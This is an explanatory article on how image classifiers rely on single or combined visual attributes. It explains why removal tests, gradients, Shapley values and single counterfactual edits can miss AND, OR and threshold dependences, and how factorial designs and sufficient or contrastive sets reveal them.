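# Single and combined attribute reliance in vision models, and how to test for it

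## What it means for a decision to rest on one attribute or several

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bench", "bus" or "ladybug". Developers train it on labelled photographs, but the labels do not determine which properties of the photographs it ends up using. It may recognize benches by their shape, by wooden planks, by the sea in the background, or by some mixture of these. An attribute is any property of a picture that can be present or absent, or vary by degree, and research on attribute reliance tries to find out which attributes a classifier uses.

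Detectors that rely on the same attributes can behave very differently, so a list of attributes does not fully describe what a decision rests on. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built two bench detectors that both rely on wood and beaches. The first responds fully only to wooden benches in beach settings, while the second responds fully to any bench that is wooden or on a beach. A wooden bench in a city square therefore gets a reduced score from the first and a high score from the second. With a third attribute, a backrest, the example can show all the basic forms of such dependence.

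### From picture to decision

Most image classifiers are neural networks. In the convolutional kind, as *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes it, convolutional layers extract visual features from the picture and classification layers use them to predict the class. The final layer typically multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, a number without upper or lower limit. A fixed formula then turns the logit s into a probability p between 0 and 1:

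p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), or the other way round, s = log(p / (1 − p)).

(Where the classes exclude each other, the formula also takes in the logits of the rival classes, so that the probabilities sum to 1.)

The last step is the decision, which many systems make by picking the class with the highest score. Others accept every class whose probability passes a cut-off, which makes sense when a photograph may show several objects; *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) sets the cut-off at 0.3. Some models give other kinds of score. For CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, Li and colleagues used the similarity between a picture and a sentence such as "A picture of a scientist" as the score.

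### Changing an attribute and merely observing it

A model relies on an attribute if changing the attribute, with the rest of the picture held fixed, changes the score in at least some context. This is a stricter condition than a correlation between attribute and score. Suppose a detector responds only to wood, and we test it on 100 photographs of benches. Fifty benches are wooden, 40 of them with a backrest, and fifty are metal, 10 of them with a backrest. The detector accepts 40 of the 50 benches that have a backrest and 10 of the 50 that don't. Removing the backrests would not change any score. Acceptance correlates with backrests only because people built more of the wooden benches with them.

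An automated agent made this kind of mistake when Li and colleagues used it to probe their wooden-or-beach detector. It reported that the detector had a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden.

The solution is to intervene, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and overriding whatever normally determines it. Kelly and Chockler (2025) apply this causal concept to images in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. For the bench, intervening means replacing the planks with steel while keeping the backrest, beach and light the same. This is hard to do with photographs. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used an image generator to edit out suspected shortcuts, which are attributes that predict the label in the training data but do not define the class. Only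 14 to 43 percent of the edits that passed an automatic check had actually changed the background to the other type.

### Five forms of dependence

Suppose every picture shows a bench, and 1 and 0 mark each attribute as present or absent. The simplest detector depends on one attribute, here wood. An AND rule gives a high score only if all the attributes in the set are present, and an OR rule gives a high score if any of them is. Under an additive rule, each attribute adds its own amount to the score, whatever else is in the picture. A threshold rule accepts the picture when the weighted total of the attributes present reaches a fixed level, which here any two of the three attributes are enough to reach.

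| Wood | Backrest | Beach | One decisive (wood) | AND | OR | Additive (logit) | Threshold (any two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | −3 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | yes | −1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | no | yes | −1 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | no | yes | −1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes | +1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | yes | +1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | no | yes | +1 | yes |
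| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | +3 | yes |

A real detector may well mix these pure types, for instance by requiring wood and either a backrest or a beach.

The additive column holds numbers because an additive rule alone does not determine a decision. Its logit starts at −3 and rises by 2 for each attribute present. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) states the defining property of such a rule, which is that a given change in one variable changes the log-odds (another name for the logit) by the same amount whatever the values of the others.

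The logits −3, −1, +1 and +3 correspond to probabilities of about 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. A system that accepts pictures with a probability above 0.5 therefore accepts exactly those with two or more attributes, as in the last column of the table. The detector is thus additive in the logit, but its decisions follow a threshold rule. A cut-off of 0.2 gives the OR column instead, and a cut-off of 0.9 gives the AND column. If the attributes add unequal amounts, a single attribute can even decide the outcome. For example, if wood adds 6 and the other two add 1 each, the logit is at most −1 without wood and at least +3 with it. At a cut-off of 0.5, wood alone then determines the decision, although all three attributes affect the logit.

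Alavi analyses a simplified model in which the attribute that defines the class and all the shortcuts add to or subtract from one total, and the picture gets the right label if the total is positive. Changing one attribute can therefore shift the total without changing the label. This also happened in trained networks. With eight shortcuts that could stand in for each other, changing one moved the logit but rarely flipped the prediction, because the others outweighed it.

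### Sets that keep the decision and sets that change it

A set of attributes is sufficient if the model's decision stays the same when everything else is removed. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. A set is contrastive if removing all of its attributes together changes the decision. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of set over named concepts instead of pixels, and calls a minimal sufficient set an "abductive explanation".

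| Rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive | {wood} | {wood} |
| AND | {wood, backrest, beach} | {wood}, {backrest}, {beach} |
| OR | {wood}, {backrest}, {beach} | {wood, backrest, beach} |
| Threshold | {wood, backrest}, {wood, beach}, {backrest, beach} | the same three pairs |

The AND and OR rows mirror each other because sufficient and contrastive sets are dual, as *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) notes. Sufficient sets explain why the model chose this class, and contrastive sets explain why it did not choose another. Every minimal contrastive set contains at least one attribute from each minimal sufficient set, and no attribute that could be removed without breaking this condition. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so the complete list of one kind is enough to work out the other.

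An attribute that is enough for a decision when everything else is removed may not be enough when other attributes are present. A stronger definition requires the decision to stay the same whatever values the other attributes take. For the bench rules the two definitions agree, since adding an attribute never turns a yes into a no. In real classifiers, adding information can change the decision. Kelly and Chockler found a small patch of a ladybug photograph that was enough on its own for the class "ladybug". Adding a few more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to a young newt, but the whole photograph was again classified as a ladybug.

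Redundancy means that two or more attributes can stand in for each other, so losing one changes little. Both the OR rule and the threshold rule show redundancy in the full picture, with every attribute present, because the bench is still accepted after any single attribute is removed. This is also why some tests of one attribute at a time cannot distinguish certain forms.

Interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, describe it as a case where the effect of one feature depends on the state of another, and give the example of image patches with the ears, nose and eyes of a dog. For wood and beach, with the backrest held fixed and f standing for the score, the interaction is

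f(wood and beach) − f(wood only) − f(beach only) + f(neither).

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the AND rule with a backrest gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and the OR rule without a backrest gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The threshold rule gives +1 without a backrest and −1 with one, because a bench without a backrest needs both wood and beach, while a bench with one needs only either. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses the same kind of difference, taken between one feature and all the rest. The study labels a feature "amplified" if the context strengthens its effect and "redundant" if the other features already supply that effect.

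For the additive rule, the interaction in the logit is 0. In the probability, it is about +0.24 without a backrest and −0.24 with one, only because of the formula that converts logits to probabilities. A claim that two attributes interact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) uses the class logit as the score for classifiers.

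### One picture and a whole class

A truth table describes the detector over all pictures of benches. Each picture falls in one row, and its explanation covers that row and any others an experimenter can reach by changing the picture. Under an OR rule, a backless wooden bench in a park scores high because of the wood, and a backless steel bench on the coast gets the same score because of the beach. Both explanations are correct, but each gives only part of the rule.

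Averaging over a class can hide this difference. With 50 benches of the first sort and 50 of the second, removing the wood from every picture that has it makes the detector accept 50 fewer pictures out of 100, an average drop of one half. A different detector that lost half its score on each of 100 wooden benches would produce the same average. Canizales and colleagues keep the cases separate by first finding the minimal sets for each picture. They then count how many pictures each set covers, among all pictures of a class that the model treats alike. Different sets covered different groups of pictures, and a single picture could have hundreds or thousands of minimal sets.

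### Attributes with and without a place

Some attributes, such as a backrest or a beach, occupy their own region of a picture, so an experimenter can cover them with a grey patch. The wood of a bench can't be covered separately, because a patch that hides the wood also hides the bench. Colour and texture raise the same difficulty, as does the age of a person in the picture, which Li and colleagues include among the attributes that a detector may depend on.

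The difference is clearest in artificial examples. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) adds two kinds of shortcut to small photographs: a line of three coloured pixels in the upper left corner, and a faint mask of random noise spread over the whole image. Covering the corner removes the first, but removing the second would require covering the entire image. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) examines small sets of spatial frequencies (fine or coarse patterns of light and dark) that are even less visible but contribute heavily to classification. Methods that search over image regions can therefore directly handle only some of these attributes, and the rest require edits that change a property throughout an object or scene.

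### Why the form matters

Suppose an auditor reports that the bench detector "relies on wood", and a user takes this to mean that the detector accepts wooden benches and rejects others. If the true rule is AND, the user will be wrong in three of the eight rows, because the detector rejects three of the wooden benches. If the true rule is OR, the user will also be wrong in three rows, because the detector accepts three benches without wood.

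An incomplete report of a model's shortcuts also leads to an incomplete repair, because many methods for removing shortcuts require knowing beforehand which ones are present (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). For example, a detector with an OR rule for wood and beach will still accept anything on a beach after it stops responding to wood. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) warns that models with several such cues can fail unpredictably when any one of them disappears or changes.

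Correcting a model's reliance on only some shortcuts can also make some errors more common. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) observed that most earlier work assumed a single shortcut in the training data, and found that reducing reliance on one often increased reliance on another. Alavi trained networks on cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts and then neutralised four of them. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only shortcuts from the other four pointed to the wrong animal. The additive rule explains this drop, because the four neutralised shortcuts had favoured the right answer and no longer offset the rest.

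### Where the single-attribute assumption enters

Few researchers would say outright that a classifier uses one attribute at a time, but the format of their results implies it. A heat map colours each region of a picture by its estimated influence on the score, so a reader who looks for the hottest spot finds one region. Concept-sensitivity methods measure how the output responds to a named concept such as "striped" or "wooden" and return one number per concept. Tsang and colleagues list several of the most popular explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, that consider the effect of each feature individually.

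Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the decision, such as replacing planks with steel slats. A method that returns a single edit gives only one contrastive set, even if there are several. In an audit, the assumption that a decision rests on one attribute may arise only because the investigator stops after finding one that moves the score and goes on to the next class. Li and colleagues think this is probably why their automated agent found both attributes in only one of five either-or detectors.

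## Why tests of one attribute at a time can fail

An auditor who tests every attribute, rather than stopping at the first influential one, can still be misled if each test changes only one attribute. For some rules, this happens even when the auditor measures every score without error. Four small rules for benches show where the standard tests fail.

The first three rules use only wood and beach. They are an AND rule, an OR rule, and a sum in which each attribute adds one half to the score. The fourth is the threshold rule that needs any two of wood, beach and backrest. A yes again counts as 1 and a no as 0, so under all four rules a picture with every attribute scores 1 and a picture with none scores 0.

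### Removal and addition tests

A removal test takes one attribute out of the full picture, and an addition test puts one into a picture that lacks all of them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by withholding parts of its input, defines the two effects of an attribute i as

removal effect = f(all attributes) − f(all except i)

addition effect = f(only i) − f(none),

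where f is the score. Most of the one-at-a-time methods in the survey use removal, for instance by covering one region of a picture after another. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Removal effects | Addition effects |
|---|---|---|
| AND (wood, beach) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| OR (wood, beach) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Sum (wood, beach) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Any two of three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The removal test misses redundancy. Under the OR rule, removing either the beach or the wood leaves the score at 1, because the other is still present. The addition test misses conjunction, because under the AND rule neither attribute raises the score alone. Both tests miss the two-of-three rule. Removing one of the three attributes leaves the two that the rule needs, so the score stays at 1, and adding just one to an empty picture doesn't raise it.

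Running both tests therefore separates AND, OR and the sum, but it makes the three attributes of the last rule look as if the model ignores them. An auditor could still notice that the score rises by 1 between the empty and the full picture, while the measured effects add up to 0. This mismatch shows that some attributes matter jointly, but not which ones, because an irrelevant fourth attribute, such as an armrest, would also show zero effect in both tests.

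The problem gets worse with more attributes. If a rule requires at least k of n attributes, removing one from the full picture has an effect only when k = n, and adding one to a picture with none has an effect only when k = 1. With ten attributes, both tests show no effect for every k from two to nine. Testing all combinations would avoid this, but it takes 2ⁿ pictures, or 1,024 for ten attributes, while the removal test needs only the full picture and ten edited ones.

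Researchers who study how language models work internally face the same difficulty. They can remove information by replacing one component's output with a corrupted version during a normal run ("noising"), or add it by restoring one component's correct output during a corrupted run ("denoising"). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a component C that depends on A and B. Noising finds both inputs if C needs both, and denoising finds both if either one is enough for C.

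*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to classify connections. A connection that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate, and one that both detect belongs to an additive gate. If the two tests aren't equally sensitive, some additive connections end up in the wrong class. A component that needed any two of three inputs would appear in none of the classes if the experimenter tested each input separately.

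### Gradients and saturation

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. It needs no edited pictures, but it describes the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture at hand. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a small network where this fails. It has two inputs, i₁ and i₂, and computes

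h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), then y = 1 − h.

The output y is the sum of two inputs, i₁ and i₂, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so a small change in either one doesn't change the output, and both gradients are 0. Setting one input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the sum is still 1. This is called saturation, and for inputs that can only be 0 or 1, it is the OR rule.

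DeepLIFT, the method Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares the input with a reference input, here i₁ = i₂ = 0. From the reference to the actual input, 1 − i₁ − i₂ falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while h falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT therefore counts each unit of change in 1 − i₁ − i₂ as half a unit of change in h. Each input accounts for one unit of the change in 1 − i₁ − i₂, so each gets a credit of ½ for the rise in y.

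Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, follow a straight path from a reference x′ (for pictures, often a black image) to the input x and accumulate the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

In the saturated network, the gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so each input again gets ½. With both methods, the credits add up to the full difference between the score of the input and the score of the reference. But both methods would also give each input ½ if the network computed the sum with weights of one half, so they remove the false zeros without showing that either input alone would have been enough.

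For rules that resemble AND, the methods can divide credit differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. A later version of DeepLIFT, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, also splits the credit equally.

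Shrikumar and colleagues found this problem in a network they trained on simulated DNA sequences, where one label required two short patterns to appear together. When a sequence contained both patterns, integrated gradients and the simpler version of DeepLIFT sometimes gave one of them a score of zero or less. The later version of DeepLIFT corrected this. Saturation seemed less of a problem for handwritten digits, where integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient multiplied by the input.

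Switching off a single unit in an object recognition network often did not change its prediction. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) ranked the network's filters (internal feature detectors) by importance for each of 100 photographs, then switched off the top ones until the predicted class changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, and more than ten for three of the photographs. They also compared several importance scores with the effect of switching off one filter at a time. A simple gradient-based score agreed best, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.79 for their own method. They attribute this to the comparison itself, because switching off single filters is much like computing a gradient. Agreement between a gradient and a test that removes one filter at a time is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since both can miss the same redundancy.

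### The Shapley value

The Shapley value takes into account every context in which an attribute could appear. Imagine putting the attributes into an empty picture one by one, in random order. The Shapley value of an attribute is the average change in score at the moment it enters. For n attributes, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a formula that can be written as

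φᵢ = Σ w(|S|) × [f(S and i) − f(S)], with w(k) = k! (n − k − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of the other attributes, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. With two attributes, both weights are ½, so the Shapley value is just the average of the addition effect and the removal effect. With three, the weight is ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each set of one, and ⅓ for the set of two. For wood, this gives:

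| Rule | Calculation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 | ½ |
| OR | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 | ½ |
| Sum | ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ | ½ |
| Any two of three | ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅙ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 | ⅓ |

The other attributes get the same values as wood. Under the AND rule, an attribute raises the score only if it enters second, and under the OR rule only if it enters first. Each happens in half of the orders, so averaging over the orders gives the same value for both rules. The ⅓ in the last row does not identify the two-of-three rule either. Any rule that treats its attributes alike divides the total equally among them, so an AND rule, an OR rule or an equally weighted sum of three attributes would also give ⅓ each.

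Fumagalli and colleagues split the score into an odd part and an even part, and prove that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part, so it misses the even part. For a set S of attributes, the odd part is half the difference between f(S) and the score of the picture that contains exactly the attributes S lacks. The even part is half the sum of the same two scores.

| Attributes present | Odd part (AND, OR and sum) | Even part, AND | Even part, OR | Even part, sum |
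|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| One | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

All three rules have the same odd part and differ only in the even part. Fumagalli and colleagues rightly call the even part irrelevant for calculating Shapley values, so a more accurate estimate of those values would not help an auditor tell the rules apart.

### Is dividing the credit enough?

Defenders of such scores can reply that the scores are meant to divide the credit for a prediction, not to describe the rule the model follows. *Explaining by Removing* argues that a model's dependences are generally too complex to communicate in full, so users need a concise summary. Sundararajan and colleagues say that their work does not address interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

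The Shapley value is the only way to divide the total among attributes that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, attributes with equal effects get equal shares, attributes with no effect get nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's shares. It can also show reliance that single-attribute tests miss. For the two-of-three rule, it gives a positive share to all three attributes and nothing to an irrelevant armrest, while the removal and addition tests give zero to all four.

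People often want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do with a different picture. If wood and beach each have a Shapley value of ½, removing the wood could lower the score to 0, to ½ or not at all. A developer also cannot tell from these values whether stopping the detector from responding to beaches would be enough. Answering these questions requires more information, such as the interaction scores that *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) treats as the elementary factors behind the Shapley value.

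Some advocates of Shapley values have claimed that they do more than divide credit. Strumbelj and Kononenko wrote in a 2010 paper, quoted in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), that the properties of the Shapley value ensure that "any effect the features might have" on the output will show up in the contributions. For the AND and OR rules, this is true only in a weak sense. Both attributes get a positive number, but the number is the same under both rules, even though they are opposite kinds of dependence.

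Other critics argue that Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that, for some classifiers and inputs, a relevant feature gets a value of 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but leaves open how common such functions are.

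This cannot happen with the bench rules, as long as "removed" always means the same absent state. Adding an attribute never lowers their score, so an attribute that raises it in even one context gets a positive Shapley value. In an image classifier, adding an attribute can lower the score. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies features that lower a class's score in the full picture but may raise it when little else is visible. Suppose a red marker adds 1 to the score for "cat" in an otherwise empty picture, and subtracts ½ when the cat is there. If the cat is treated as a single attribute, the marker's Shapley value is ½ × 1 − ½ × ½ = +¼, although removing the marker from the actual picture would raise the score.

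Nagarajan and colleagues planted such a marker in all the dog pictures and some of the cat pictures in a training set. They found that Shapley values often gave these distracting features more credit than an alternative called the least core did. The least core divides credit to keep any group of features from getting much less than it would score by itself. It may be better at exposing a harmful feature, but it also returns one number per feature, so it has the same difficulty describing a rule.

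### Listing the sets

Sufficient and contrastive sets avoid this difficulty because they can contain several attributes. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that, for an individual prediction, the sets of each kind are the minimal hitting sets of the other kind. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set on a list. This duality builds on a result about diagnosing faults that Raymond Reiter published in 1987.

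Under the bench rules, the decision stays the same if an auditor removes some attributes but leaves one sufficient set intact. To change the decision, the auditor has to remove at least one attribute from every sufficient set.

- **OR:** The minimal sufficient sets are {wood} and {beach}. Breaking both means removing both attributes, so the only minimal contrastive set is {wood, beach}. Going back, an auditor can hit that one set with either wood or beach, which gives the two sufficient sets again.
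- **Any two of three:** The minimal sufficient sets are {wood, beach}, {wood, backrest} and {beach, backrest}. Removing only the wood leaves the third pair intact. Removing any two attributes breaks all three pairs, so the minimal contrastive sets are the same three pairs.

This also explains the removal and addition effects in the table. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a feature forms a contrastive set by itself exactly when it occurs in every sufficient set. For yes-or-no rules like these, a removal test finds only such features, and an addition test finds only sufficient sets with a single member. The two-of-three rule has neither, so both tests find nothing.

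A method that returns just one set gives a partial account, and the same set can fit several rules. The sufficient set {wood} fits both OR and a rule that uses only wood. The contrastive set {wood} fits both AND and the wood-only rule. The pair {wood, beach} is a minimal sufficient set under both AND and two-of-three, and a minimal contrastive set under both OR and two-of-three. Methods that search for the smallest explanation make this worse, because once they have found attributes sufficient for the decision, including a backup would only make the explanation larger.

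For these rules, a complete list of either the minimal sufficient sets or the minimal contrastive sets includes every relevant attribute. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set if and only if it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. Such lists can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all the sets for tree-based classifiers on six datasets of tabular records, and found an average of 1.8 minimal sufficient sets per record on one dataset and 59.2 on another. It can be quicker to find the contrastive sets first and derive the sufficient ones from them, as *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes, although finding a smallest hitting set is itself hard in general.

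For image classifiers, the duality depends on which definition of "sufficient" a method uses. Ignatiev and colleagues use the stronger one, under which the decision must hold for all values of the other features, while many image methods only check that it holds when everything else is masked. The ladybug patch that Kelly and Chockler found is sufficient only in the weaker sense. An experimenter could change the decision to "newt" by masking everything except the patch and a few extra pixels. The duality fails because the masked pixels include none of the patch.

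### Concept scores and single edits

A concept-sensitivity score is also a gradient. It measures how much the model's output changes when its internal representation of a picture moves slightly towards a concept such as "wooden", so it can fall to 0 when the output saturates. If a detector with an OR rule already responds fully to the beach, a little more or less wood doesn't change its output, and the score for wood is 0. With an AND rule, the score for wood is 0 in pictures that are far from having a beach. The average score over many pictures therefore depends on how often they contain the other attribute.

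Researchers may also never test the right concept. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a network may represent images differently from people, so it is unclear how a method that starts from human concepts could find every concept that matters.

When a counterfactual edit changes one attribute and flips the decision, that attribute forms a contrastive set with one member. The flip is solid evidence that the attribute matters in that picture, but it doesn't show that the attribute would be enough alone. For example, under the AND rule, replacing the wood with steel flips the decision, even though wood without a beach scores 0.

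Attributes can matter even when changing any one of them leaves the model's answer the same. This happens in a full picture under both the OR rule and the two-of-three rule. Ignatiev and colleagues found an example in a classifier that distinguished genuine handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one genuine 6, changing one pixel near the edge was often enough to flip the answer. Some pixels in the middle also had high importance scores, but the answer flipped only when two of them changed together.

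## Tests and scores for attributes in combination

Some dependences show up only when an auditor changes several attributes together. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), which introduces an image-editing method for explaining classifiers, notes that changing attributes one at a time may barely move a classifier's logit, while changing the same attributes together moves it substantially. But the number of combinations doubles with every extra attribute, so auditors often test only some of them. They then can't tell apart rules that differ only on the combinations they left out.

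### Choosing the combinations

A full factorial test shows the model every combination of the attributes. For k attributes that are either present or absent, this takes 2ᵏ versions of a picture, or 32 for five attributes. The results form a complete truth table for that picture, so they identify any rule that uses only these attributes.

Photographs rarely cover every combination of attributes, so researchers often render or generate the images. The image set in *Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) has 23,040 images, which show every combination of 8 shapes, 12 colours and 10 surface patterns in 24 variations of pose, lighting and background. Every colour occurs equally often with every shape and pattern, so a preference for one colour can't come from the shapes it appears with. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*,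 applied the same design to ordinary images by treating ten patches of each image as the attributes, which gives 1,024 combinations of visible and masked patches.

A smaller design starts from the full picture and removes at most two attributes at a time. For k attributes, this takes 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 versions, or 16 for five attributes. It finds every contrastive set with one or two members, which is enough to identify the two-of-three rule that the removal and addition tests failed to identify. It misses any backup that fails only when three attributes are removed together.

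A fractional factorial design also uses fewer pictures, but spreads them over the whole range of combinations. For five attributes, an auditor can show only the 16 combinations with an odd number of attributes present. Each attribute is present in half of the pictures, and for any two attributes, the four combinations of presence and absence occur equally often. The table shows what an auditor can learn from the two 16-picture designs about rules that require a certain number of the five attributes.

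| Attributes required | Removing at most two: decision with 5, 4, 3 present | Half fraction: decision with 5, 3, 1 present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no |
| 3 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no |
| 4 | yes, yes, no | yes, no, no |
| 5 | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |

The removal design identifies each of the two strictest rules but cannot distinguish the other three from one another. The half fraction cannot distinguish a threshold of two from a threshold of three, or a threshold of four from a threshold of five. In general, it cannot separate the interaction of two attributes from the interaction of the remaining three, so it works well only if interactions among three or more attributes are small, an assumption that threshold rules violate.

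With three attributes, four pictures can fail to distinguish basic rules. If the auditor shows each attribute alone and then all three together, AND and two-of-three both give no, no, no, yes. If the auditor instead shows a picture with none of the attributes and then one of each pair, OR and two-of-three both give no, yes, yes, yes.

An auditor who suspects more backups can also add up to two attributes to an empty picture. For five attributes, the removal and addition designs together make up the full factorial test. For ten attributes, they need 112 pictures instead of 1,024, but they can't distinguish between rules that require anywhere from three to eight attributes.

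### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has four photographs of backless benches and edits each into four versions. The logits below are invented, and the detector accepts a picture if its logit is above 0.

| Photograph | Neither | Wood only | Beach only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.6 | 2.2 |
| B | −2.6 | −2.2 | −2.0 | 2.8 |
| C | −3.4 | −2.6 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| D | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.4 | 2.4 |
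| Mean | −3.0 | −2.4 | −2.5 | 2.2 |

The main effect of an attribute is its average effect over the contexts tested. Adding wood raises the mean by 0.6 without a beach and by 4.7 with one, so its main effect is 2.65. The same calculation gives 2.55 for the beach. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of wood, 4.7 − 0.6 = 4.1. The detector accepts the four pictures with both attributes and rejects the other twelve, which looks like an AND rule.

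The auditor then adds a backrest to all sixteen pictures. The means are now −2.6 with neither wood nor beach, 1.9 with wood, 1.8 with a beach and 2.6 with both. The interaction between wood and beach is 2.6 − 1.9 − 1.8 − 2.6 = −3.7, which looks like an OR rule. All eight means fit a detector that needs any two of the three attributes. The auditor could not have seen this from the original sixteen pictures, because none had a backrest.

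The interaction between wood and beach is only 0.2 when averaged over pictures with and without a backrest. A report that gave only the main effects and this average would describe the detector as almost additive.

### Logit, probability or decision

In the first half of the example, the interaction is 4.1 in logits and about 0.79 in probability, so the diagnosis is the same on both scales. The choice of scale would matter for an additive rule, because the interaction would appear only in the probability. Published scores use different scales. For example, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the log-odds of the correct class, while Oh uses the probability of the predicted class.

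The logit is better for testing whether the model adds up its evidence, while measuring the decision is better for finding out what a user will see. When several classes compete, the logit of one class can rise while its probability falls. For example, an edit that raises the logit of "bench" by 1 and that of "sofa" by 3 can make "bench" less probable. Log-odds avoid this problem because they account for the rival classes.

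### Graded attributes

Some attributes vary by degree, such as how much of a bench is wooden. The auditor can vary the amount to find the threshold where the decision changes. If the score never falls as the amount grows, the auditor can halve the remaining range with each picture, so seven pictures locate the threshold to within one percent of the original range.

Finding the threshold for one attribute with and without the other shows how the two combine. Suppose the logit is −3 + 4w + 2b, where w is the wooden share of the bench and b is 1 if there is a beach and 0 otherwise. The logit is then positive when w exceeds 0.75 without a beach, or 0.25 with one. Under an AND rule, no amount of wood would be enough without a beach, while under an OR rule, a beach would be enough without any wood.

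The amount is hard to control precisely. In text-guided image editors, according to *Causal-Adapter* (2025), the main control is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the generator follows the instruction. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that small fixed editing steps barely changed the image, while large ones made it unrealistic. Auditors should therefore measure the amount in the finished picture. For instance, *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts generated objects into three sizes by whether they fill less than 20 percent of the picture, 20 to 70 percent, or more.

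### Side effects of editing

An edit can change more than the auditor intended. *Causal-Adapter* reports that edits often altered the background or unrelated attributes, and that the result depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. The risk is greatest when attributes occur together in the training data. In an example from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a single edit changed a person's hair colour, gender and makeup because the method pushed the picture straight across the boundary between the classifier's two classes, so the auditor would credit the whole effect to one attribute.

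*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check of image edits. One program marks the region where the edit should happen, and another aligns the old and new pictures to correct for small shifts. To pass, an edit must change enough pixels inside the region and few outside it. This catches changes to the background but misses unintended changes to the bench itself, such as steel planks that are also shinier and thinner than the wooden ones.

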